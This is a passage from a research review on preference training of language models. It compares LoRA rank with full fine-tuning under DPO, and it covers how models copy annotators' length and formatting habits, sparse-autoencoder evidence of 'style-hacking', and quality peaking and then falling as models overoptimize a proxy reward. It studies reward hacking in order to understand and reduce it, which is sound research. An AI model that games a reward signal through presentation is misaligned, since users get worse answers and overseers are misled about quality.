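*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of copied habits under DPO, but it didn't vary the rank. It used MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 annotators made each choice. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. After DPO, the fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote answers averaging 96 tokens (word-pieces) longer than the reference model's. With rank-32 adapters, Llama-3.1-8B's answers became 68 tokens longer and Mistral-7B's 82.

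The two adapted models had the same rank and training recipe, so rank can't explain the difference between them. The results also don't show that the adapters prevented the models from learning a habit that full fine-tuning would have copied, because the fully fine-tuned model was much smaller and from a different family.

The annotators preferred formatted answers about as strongly as longer ones, choosing the answer with Markdown (the marks that produce headings and bullet points) over the one without 73% of the time. Yet DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. The share of formatted answers rose from 58% to 62% in the small model and from 56% to 57% in Llama, both within the variation between seeds. The effect may have been small because the two answers differed in formatting in only 26% of judgements, compared with 59% for length.

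The models had still learned something about formatting. DPO's implicit reward correctly predicted the annotator's choice about 7 percentage points more often when only one answer had Markdown than when both or neither did. Counting headings in the models' output would not have revealed this.

Length can make an answer better, so Ferrara and colleagues also introduced a preference that couldn't reflect quality. They signed each answer with a first name that earlier research had associated with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then chose between answers. On average, they preferred women's names and names associated with Black Americans, although a third of them had the opposite preference on race. The reference model gave each group of names about equal probability.

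Before training Llama, the researchers used the 0.5-billion-parameter model to test whether a rank-32 adapter would copy the habit as strongly as full fine-tuning. They ran each setting once.

| Training with DPO | Learning rate | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a name associated with Black Americans | KL divergence per token | Reward model's score without the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
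| None (reference model) | – | 49.8% | 51.7% | – | −3.30 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 96.4% | 99.2% | 0.037 | −2.75 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 95.2% | 98.8% | 0.038 | −2.71 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00002 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.032 | −2.46 |

At the lower learning rate, the adapter copied the habit almost exactly as much as full fine-tuning did, though it trained far fewer parameters. The odds of a woman's name were about 20 to 1 with the adapter and about 27 to 1 with full fine-tuning. Quadrupling the adapter's learning rate raised its odds to about 250 to 1, a larger change than is apparent from the percentages.

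When two answers were identical except for the gender of the name, the annotators' choices favoured the woman's name by 0.95 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, a model that reached DPO's exact solution would multiply the odds of such a name by $e^{0.95/0.1}$, or about 13,000. The labels and β set this limit. All three runs stopped far short of it, at a point determined by the learning rate and the number of steps.

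Copying the names didn't visibly reduce quality. The reward model scored all three trained versions above the reference, and the differences among them were no larger than those between seeds, but no people rated the results. The lack of a visible drop is consistent with the planted habit affecting only the last line of an answer. A habit that affects the whole answer might reduce quality more.

### Low rank as a brake on drift

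A small adapter might indirectly limit how much style the model copies, by keeping it close to the starting model. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) found some early support for this when they trained a LLaMA model with PPO and LoRA. Removing the KL penalty, which normally limits divergence from the starting model, did not reduce performance on their automatic evaluation. In a 2026 technical report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, this divergence grew with rank.

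Neither result shows that low rank limits how far training can move a model. Sun and colleagues' comparison changed the penalty, not the rank, and the run may have been too short for removing the penalty to matter. Divergence can also grow with rank because the updates get larger, as they do when α/r is held constant.

Low rank isn't mathematically guaranteed to limit overfitting either. Rank limits how many independent directions a correction has, but not how strong it is in any of them. If $BA$ has rank 1, so does $100BA$. In the earlier toy example, changing only the score advantage of formatting could make the model almost stop giving the plain answer. A rank-1 adapter that can represent formatting could make that change if training pushed it far enough.

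A low rank may still slow a model's changes during training, because it leaves fewer directions in which to reduce the loss. Runs by Ferrara and colleagues show that this needn't happen at rank 32, where the KL divergence was 0.038 with the adapter and 0.037 with full fine-tuning. The close match is partly by design, because they had looked for a learning rate at which the adapter would reproduce full fine-tuning. It still means a developer can undo whatever restraint the adapter provides by raising the learning rate.

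Limiting drift might not reduce copied style, even when it succeeds. The adapter trained at the higher learning rate favoured the planted names most strongly, yet it had the smallest KL divergence of the three trained models. KL divergence is averaged over every token in an answer, so smaller changes elsewhere can offset a larger change in the signature.

### Rank compared with the other settings

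The best argument for treating rank as a real control is that a larger adapter can store more exceptions. Ma's experiments showed this with wrong labels, where the lowest rank did best even after separate tuning. Preference data also contain careless choices, and a low rank may keep a model from memorising them. The loss of accuracy with separate or non-linear maps is another reason to suspect that extra flexibility also makes models rely more on wording.

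But in Blair and colleagues' experiments, the choice of training examples mattered almost as much as rank. Moving from the best rank to the worst lowered the score on real votes by 4.9 points. Keeping rank 16 but replacing both rewritten comments in each training example with easier ones lowered it by 4.2, which left the model slightly worse than before training. Swapping the correct and incorrect comments in 30% of the examples lowered it by only 0.8, although accuracy on the conflicting cases fell from 80% to 64%. At rank 16 and with so few steps, random labeling mistakes hurt predictions of real votes much less than examples that taught the wrong distinction.

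Ferrara and colleagues reduced the copied habits without touching the rank, by changing the loss. They gave each annotator $k$ a number $\theta_k$ for how much that person favours a feature, such as a long answer or a woman's name. If $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it, the probability of choosing the first answer becomes

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

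Training estimates $\theta_k$ together with the model. When an annotator's liking for a feature explains a choice, that pair influences the model less. With the same rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, this method lowered the probability of a woman's name from 97% to 49%, near the reference model's 47%, without reducing the reward model's score. On MultiPref, it removed about half of the added length.

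The method needs someone to name the feature in advance because the predicted choices stay the same if a constant $c$ is added to the reward of every answer that has the feature and subtracted from every annotator's $\theta_k$. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether long answers are better or the annotators are all biased toward them. Ferrara and colleagues resolve this by keeping the feature about as common as it was in the reference model, or by choosing a target.

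Changing the rank doesn't add the missing information. If a real difference in quality takes more capacity to represent than a preference for length, lowering the rank could even remove some of what the adapter learns about quality while keeping the preference for length.

On this evidence, adjusting rank is more likely to limit memorising than to limit the copying of a shared style, which depends more directly on the choice of pairs, the loss, the learning rate and the length of training. If quality falls at a higher rank, a developer can first lower the learning rate at that rank and check whether the fall remains. If it does, judgements from other readers would help to distinguish memorising from a copied habit, as in the earlier toy example.

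## What preference training changes inside the model

Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO can teach a model something about formatting that barely shows in its answers. Other researchers have looked for copied style in the model's internal activity instead.

### An adapter made of labelled features

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock:

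$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. For any token, most $f_i$ are zero. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as em dashes or the start of a paragraph.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built an adapter that can act only through such features. They froze the chat versions of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and attached a public sparse autoencoder at layer 12. It had about 65,000 features for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger one. For each token, the adapter reads the activation, computes a number $z_i$ for every feature, and changes that feature by

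$$v_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau_i,\, 0)$$

where $\tau_i$ is a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a $z_i$ of 0.3 turns the feature up by 0.2, a $z_i$ of −0.3 turns it down by 0.2, and a $z_i$ of 0.05 leaves it alone. The autoencoder then converts the changes back into a correction to the activation, and the rest of the model runs as usual. A penalty on the size of the changes keeps most of them at zero. On average, the adapter changed 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

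Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter for ten epochs on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. A reward model, not a person, annotated the version they used. They trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and needs no reference model.

The adapter differs from LoRA in that it can use different directions for every token. For any one token, though, it acts like a low-rank correction to the later matrices, with a rank no higher than the number of features it changes. On the smaller model, a much simpler method, adding one fixed direction to every token's activation, lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, compared with 2.58 for the full adapter. A correction with almost no capacity therefore achieved more than a third of the full adapter's improvement.

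### How much of the improvement came from style

Ferrao and colleagues categorized the features using short descriptions of what each one responds to, generated by language models and published in the public database Neuronpedia. They used DeepSeek V3, another language model, to classify each description by whether the feature concerned "alignment" (honesty, ethics, flattery, harm, bias and refusals) and, separately, whether it concerned style (punctuation, spacing, lists, headings, code layout, length and formal or informal tone).

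The adapter's share of style features was higher than that of the features normally active in the model, by 155% for the smaller model and 256% for the larger one. Its share of alignment features was 44% lower for the smaller model and 54% lower for the larger one. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured how much the preference loss rose.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
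|---|---|---|
| Style features, normal share and share with adapter | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
| Alignment features, normal share and share with adapter | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with alignment changes switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss with style changes switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss with both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
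| Loss of a new adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, switching off style undid 58% of the improvement in loss and switching off alignment undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" and conclude that the adapter uses presentation as a proxy for quality.

The fall in alignment features is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The two categories hardly overlap, so when style's share grows, the share left for other features must shrink. If all the other categories had shrunk in proportion, alignment's share would have fallen by 37% in the smaller model and 34% in the larger one, even with no effect specific to alignment. The shares also appear to count features the adapter turns down the same way as those it turns up.

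The categories differ in size, too. The smaller model had 15,391 style features and 11,143 alignment features, while the larger model had 1,889 and 2,920. Ferrao and colleagues therefore divide each rise in loss by the number of features in the category. In the smaller model, the rise per style feature was 37 times the rise per alignment feature. For the larger model, they report this ratio as nearly 6 in one place and 4.8 in another, and their published losses give 5.5.

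But many features in a category may rarely be active. Dividing instead by each category's share of the adapter's activity makes style 13 times as important as alignment in the smaller model, but only about three-quarters as important in the larger one. This rough calculation suggests that the larger model's adapter relied on style because it used style features often, since each use had no unusual effect.

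The labels are another weak point. One of the researchers checked 300 descriptions per category for each model without seeing DeepSeek's labels, and agreed with only a little over half of its alignment labels. For the larger model, DeepSeek also missed 44 of the 67 features that the researcher considered stylistic. The researchers calculated that the ratios would still be at least 22 and 3.1 even if every wrongly included feature had no effect. That calculation doesn't account for the missed features, and the researcher judged only descriptions, so neither set of labels shows what the features do in the model.

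The missed features matter most for the last row of the table. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that couldn't use the labelled style features, the larger model still achieved 96% of the original improvement in loss. Either it predicted the preferred answers in other ways, or it was using some of the style features that DeepSeek had not labelled.

### Whether more style activity meant worse answers

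The adapter made answers much worse, as measured by AlpacaEval (with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and a correction for length) and by the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Version | 2B, wins on AlpacaEval | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, wins on AlpacaEval | 9B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.5% | 53.5% | 34.7% | 75.7% |
| With the adapter | 1.0% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| With an adapter trained without style features | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 18.6% |
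| Full fine-tuning with SimPO | – | 4.4% | – | 77.8% |

The 9B adapter reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning (2.46 against 2.74), yet its model solved no mathematics problems. Training clearly improved the loss while ruining the answers, but it is less clear that the model was copying an annotator's style. The published samples run words together, scatter bold markers and sometimes switch to another language, and no annotator writes like that. The style category included spacing and punctuation, which a model needs to write at all, so pushing those features too far could break the text regardless of what the annotator liked.

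Blocking the style features recovered only about a sixth of the lost wins in the larger model and a quarter in the smaller one. Ferrao and colleagues report no run that blocked an equal number of randomly chosen features, so it is unclear whether even this recovery was specific to style. They suspect that the collapse came from training without a KL penalty. The adapter's design also mattered. An earlier version for the smaller model used a different autoencoder and allowed negative feature values. It had almost the same preference loss (2.60), but the model still solved 44% of the mathematics problems.

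### Tone more than layout

The Ferrao study describes one unusual adapter. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined the preference pairs themselves, also from UltraFeedback. They ran chosen and rejected answers through Gemma-2-9B and recorded how often each feature at a late layer was active in each. They then selected the 50 features most associated with chosen answers and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. GPT-5-mini described these features and sorted them into four categories.

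| Category | Leaning towards chosen | Leaning towards rejected | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (topics and things) | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure (position and layout) | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Discourse features make up most of both lists, so the labels don't simply favour more or less conversational language. Chosen answers more often contained phrases that clarify a request and affirmative openings that lead into an explanation. Filler phrases, polite openings and statements of personal experience were more common in rejected answers. The only feature directly about safety, one for illegal or harmful activities, had the second-strongest lean towards rejected answers.

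Structure was rarer than in the random sample. Wedgwood and colleagues contrast this with the reliance on formatting found in the earlier study. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different layers and autoencoders, and a courteous opening might count as discourse in one scheme but fall outside "formatting-related" in the other. No person systematically checked GPT-5-mini's labels.

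The ranking also favours discourse features because it averages over about 61,000 prompts. A feature for cooking can differ between chosen and rejected answers only when the prompt involves food, whereas a feature for filler phrases can differ on almost any prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that their method brings out frequent, reusable signals, but they didn't match their random features for frequency. Content could matter a great deal for individual prompts and still be nearly absent from the top 50.

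They also tested whether these features affect answers, by turning some of them down while the model wrote. On MT-bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 4.39 to 5.02, close to the 5.05 it reached with DPO. All the features they turned down on the first turn of each conversation came from the list that leaned towards rejected answers. On AlpacaEval, however, the score fell from 21.1 to 20.0, and to 17.4 with DPO. A judge model may score the new tone higher regardless of quality, so neither test shows that other readers would find the answers better.

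### Three bold sections against two

The pairs in UltraFeedback differ in many ways at once. For *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built pairs that differed in a countable feature, the number of sections with bold headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections the model then wrote |
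|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Using DPO to train the model to prefer answers with three bold sections over answers with two raised the number of sections in its output to 81, although no answer in the training data had more than three. The model turned almost every word into a heading. Training by imitation on the same three-section answers lowered the number instead. When the preferred and rejected answers had equal numbers of sections, DPO changed almost nothing.

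DPO tends to learn from the differences between paired answers rather than from what they share, so these pairs taught the model only to write more bold sections, not how many are enough. In the earlier toy example, the annotator sometimes chose the plain answer, which limited the preference for formatting. In these pairs, the answer with more bold sections always won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite difference in scores can fully fit an answer that always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap.

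Geng and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how poor answers can improve a better model. In their mathematical version, a student and two teachers classify inputs as 0 or 1, each using a list of weights $\theta$. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ over the worse teacher's label $y_r$. For an input $x$, the quantity it tries to increase is

$$\log p(y_c\mid x) - \log p(y_r\mid x) = (y_c - y_r)\,\langle\theta, x\rangle$$

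When the teachers agree, this is zero and the student learns nothing. Averaged over random inputs, the disagreements push the student's weights in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Suppose the teachers' weights have cosine similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 with the correct weights, so the teachers are right about 60% and 53% of the time. The difference between their weights has a component of 0.2 towards the correct weights. This can improve a student that is already right 70% of the time, if the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's own.

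Geng and colleagues show that such reinforcement is rare when there are many dimensions and the teachers are typical, because unrelated errors seldom point the same way. Shared habits can still cause it. If the student already formats too heavily, and the better teacher formats more heavily than the worse one, training on their difference pushes the student to format even more. In this example, the guarantee fails once the overlap exceeds about 0.22. The theory concerns a simple classifier, but it suggests why a shared style can be more dangerous than a larger number of scattered errors.

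Training on the difference between chosen and rejected answers can also improve the quality of a model's answers. In a larger experiment, the researchers used DPO with answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen ones and answers from a model half that size as the rejected ones. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs improved from 57.2 to 63.4 on average across 11 tests, although the Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 57.5. The trained model's mathematics scores rose too, so the gain wasn't only in presentation.

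Answer quality still matters to some extent. Chosen answers from a much weaker model brought a smaller gain. Training made the student worse when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that in this case DPO was teaching the student to avoid rejected answers better than its own.

### The same models before and after post-training

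Chat models also share habits that readers recognise as machine-like. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the released chat versions of the same models. Both versions continued the openings of human-written news articles, essays, opinion pieces, stories and scientific abstracts. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length.

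Researchers measured how much of each continuation matched word sequences in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations matched most, followed by the base models' and then the chat models'. Detectors of AI-written text separated the two kinds of model much more sharply than this measure did. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

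Part of this gap comes from the prompts, because base models received plain text to continue while chat models received an instruction in their usual chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same plain text, the chat versions' detection rates were still higher by 31, 51 and 90 percentage points. Post-training seems to account for much of the difference, at least in those models.

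They then subtracted a base model's average activation from that of its chat version to get a single direction. Removing this direction from the chat model while it wrote greatly reduced Pangram's detection rate in most of the 11 models they tested, but removing random directions hardly changed it. In two models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, removing the chat direction had little effect, so their recognisable style is probably spread over more of the models' activity.

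The quality comparisons suggest that some of this style can be removed without losing everything useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the altered text 0.74 points below the unaltered chat models' text for relevance, while the base models' text scored 2.82 points below it. In a small check of 60 comparisons, people rated altered and unaltered text equally relevant but found the altered text less fluent. Some altered passages also lost detail or coherence, so the direction affects more than style.

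These findings don't isolate the effect of preference training, because released chat models are also trained to imitate written answers and follow safety rules, and any of these stages could have produced the style. But if one direction can carry so much of the style, a very small adapter may be able to do the same.

### Whether LoRA favours different habits

LoRA and full fine-tuning might still give a model different habits. According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, a paper for ICLR 2026, full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task (a "simplicity bias"), while LoRA favours features that were already common in the model's pretraining text (a "similarity bias").

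Applied to style, this predicts that both LoRA and full fine-tuning will easily learn bold headings, long answers and courteous openings, because these are simple and common in ordinary text. The methods should differ on less typical habits. Full fine-tuning should be quicker to copy something simple but rare, such as an odd symbol at the end of every answer, while LoRA should have the advantage with a familiar but complicated manner, such as the tone of a scientific abstract. This doesn't predict whether LoRA will copy more or less style overall.

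The experiments described earlier fit this account only loosely. Ferrara and colleagues' planted preference for women's names was both simple and familiar, and LoRA learned it almost exactly as much as full fine-tuning did. If Feng and colleagues are right about why low-rank adapters picked up a love of cats more strongly, LoRA has the simplicity bias rather than full fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is similarity to the model's original training text, which would have included many cat lovers.

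Other comparisons suggest that LoRA changes a model somewhat less overall. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes earlier work on instruction data in which full fine-tuning fitted the data more closely and shifted token probabilities more than LoRA did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA also forgot less when both methods did equally well on the new task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained three small models on documents about a single subject, such as baking cakes. The subject was detectable in the models' internal activity after either method, and only slightly more so after full fine-tuning.

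These comparisons give some reason to expect LoRA to learn unusual habits less than full fine-tuning does, but little reason to expect the same for common ones such as headings and length. They also don't compare LoRA at different ranks. If LoRA's bias toward familiar features comes from its limited rank, raising the rank should gradually let it learn unfamiliar habits more readily. But the bias might persist in a larger adapter if it comes from how the matrices $A$ and $B$ train together.

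## When quality peaks during training

Quality can also rise and then fall within a single training run at a fixed adapter rank. Researchers have documented this overshoot far better than any decline as rank increases, and they can mistake one for the other if they design a comparison of ranks poorly.

### Quality against distance from the starting model

Early evidence came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where human ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell. Such ratings are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used its gold reward model to trace the whole curve. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised language models against those reward models, and tracked how the gold score changed.

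They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means having the model write $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. A larger $a$ makes the initial gain larger, and a larger $b$ makes the reward model's errors cancel the gain sooner. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ with best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then remained accurate up to about 10 nats.

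The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived a formula for that region:

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This formula has the same shape as the best-of-$n$ formula. $A$ measures how well the score being optimised agrees with human ratings, and a negative $B$ means the gain is starting to flatten. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from repeated human ratings before any optimisation and used them to forecast gains on other items. They checked the forecasts only up to a divergence of 0.1 nats, so the formula can't predict where quality will peak.

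Choi and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters with DPO and scored the results with a reward model, not people. The gain was about half what an ideal update would achieve at the same divergence. Since the gain initially grows with the square root of the divergence, an ideal update would have needed about a quarter as much divergence for the same gain. Real training apparently also changes the model in ways that don't improve its score.

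### An early peak under DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss they tried seven values of $\beta$, so that some runs could move much further from the starting model than others. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

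The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch. With 128 pairs per update, that is about 180 of the epoch's 720 updates, soon after the learning rate finished its 150-step warm-up. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure can't explain the decline.

The timing is approximate because the researchers evaluated only four checkpoints per run. They also contradict themselves about which runs declined early. The main text says that runs with more room to drift did, while an appendix on the smaller models says the decline was clearest in runs with little room to drift.

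The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so these data don't show which of the two formulas is better.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause unrelated to annotator style. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of those the model could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them equal probability. One label ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal probabilities, whether they have 50% each or 1% each. In the second case, C has the other 98%, although no annotator judged it. In a small simulation with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside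 the data.

A developer can't find the peak by watching the training objective either. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

### Larger models and simple features

At the same $\beta$, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and overshot almost immediately. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL divergence, which allows a fairer comparison because the models had drifted by different amounts. The largest model was less prone to overshoot in this comparison too. With IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers, its win rate declined little or not at all.

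*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no such advantage for size. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. However, both trained against the same reward model, and larger reward models did lead to better gold scores in the study. Under DPO, the model being trained also provides the implicit reward, so a larger model may give a better measure of quality.

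Raising an adapter's rank doesn't improve the frozen model underneath, so neither result transfers directly to adapters. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in runs that stayed close to the starting model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which bears on the fear that extra capacity leads to copied style.

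If small models were too limited to learn a style, we would expect the opposite. But the measure is a share of the variation, not an amount, so a model that has barely changed could have changed mostly in how it weights length and still write answers of nearly the same length as before. When the researchers added a length penalty to DPO, the curve changed but the overshoot remained, so length wasn't the only problem.

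### Annotators who contradict themselves

If annotators' habits cause overshoot, the choice of annotators should affect it. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared three sources of labels for a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first was crowdworkers, whom they paid to choose between answers to 10,000 instructions. The second was a set of 13 simulated annotators, which they built from three OpenAI models with different prompts and whose choices they reversed at random 25% of the time. The third was GPT-4 with a single prompt and no randomness. They measured inconsistency by how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others.

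| Source of labels | Inconsistency | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no labels reversed | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 annotator | 0.10 | No |

The third row comes from a follow-up test that used only best-of-$n$. In the same test, GPT-4 with a quarter of its labels reversed also seemed to produce some overshoot, but reversing 17.5% of the labels was not enough to produce it.

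Dubois and colleagues attribute part of the overshoot with human labels to annotators' variability, which makes the reward model less accurate. In a follow-up test, they used 13 simulated annotators with different tastes, including one told to prefer long answers and another told to prefer short ones. Despite these differences, quality kept rising when they left out the randomly reversed labels. In this simulation, random inconsistency mattered more than differences between annotators.

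Random reversals don't favour any style, but they remove information. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits about the annotator's real preference, so 10,000 of them give a reward model about as much information as 1,900 consistent ones. The effect is similar to having a much smaller dataset, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reward models trained on less data led to worse overshoot.

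That study also shows that inconsistency isn't necessary. Its gold model labelled pairs by a fixed rule, always choosing the answer with the higher score, and quality still peaked and fell. Its theory helps to explain why noise can't be the whole cause. If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores still improves true quality on average. The gain only shrinks, to a fraction

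$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the gain in the score. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse among the very answers that optimisation favours. Wrong labels could lead to this if the reward model learns accidental patterns from them and the language model then exploits those patterns.

Consistent annotators may still pass on their style, even though training with the single GPT-4 annotator showed no overshoot. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so answers that copied its preferences would have scored better. Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge one checkpoint trained on GPT-4's labels, after 30 steps of PPO. It won 50% of comparisons with OpenAI's Davinci003, up from 44% before preference training. The win rate was 55% after training on human labels and 43%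 after training on the noisy simulated labels. GPT-4's labels therefore improved the answers for human readers too, but with only one checkpoint judged, we can't tell whether people would have seen a decline later.

The answers' lengths are evidence against the simplest account of copied style, that quality fell because the answers kept getting longer. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. With their labels, the average answer grew from 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps of PPO, then shrank to 624 after 80 steps and 496 after 200. Quality peaked between steps 40 and 80, so the answers were getting shorter on average while it declined.

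A consistent annotator can still be consistently wrong, which more labels from the same source won't fix. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, address this for image generators with a small set of human labels and a much larger set from a machine. Ordinary training would treat the machine's labels as if people had given them. Their loss adds a correction:

$$\underbrace{\text{loss on machine labels}}_{\text{all pairs}} + \underbrace{\text{loss on human labels} - \text{loss on machine labels}}_{\text{pairs with human labels}}$$

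Each part is an average. If the researchers randomly choose which pairs humans label, the machine's errors cancel on average, however biased it is. When only one pair in ten has a human label, each correction counts ten times as much, so mistakes in the human labels matter more. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it would preserve any habit those annotators share.

### Repetition and collapse

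More recent studies describe the text itself deteriorating. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that DPO made answers too long and sometimes repetitive. They attribute this to DPO lowering the probability of rejected answers much more than it improves the chosen ones. Their method, RoPO, rotates the model's weight vectors together, which preserves the angles between them.

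| Training | Mistral-7B, added length | Mistral-7B, wins | Llama-2-13B, added length | Llama-2-13B, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 2.5% | – | 2.3% |
| DPO | 71% | 9.7% | 26% | 8.0% |
| DPO with LoRA | 22% | 6.2% | 16% | 5.1% |
| RoPO | 32% | 11.4% | 22% | 8.9% |

These results are from AlpacaEval 2, and its win rates are corrected for length. LoRA limited the added length but also produced fewer wins. A model that had moved less far along the same curve would show the same pattern. RoPO won more often than full DPO while adding less length, which is harder to explain by a difference in drift alone.

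Yang and colleagues attribute the bad text to weight vectors that begin to point in similar directions. In the layers they measured, imitation spread the vectors out, while DPO bunched them together, more so at lower $\beta$. But a lower $\beta$ also lets the model drift further, so the bunching could be a side effect of drift rather than the cause of the bad text.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme failure in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B with a rank-32 adapter to rank four possible responses to a driving situation. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. Yet after 504 steps, almost every text it wrote had degenerated into repeating the meaningless token "textt". Similar collapses occurred in 14 of 17 base models and under full fine-tuning, so the collapse doesn't require an adapter.

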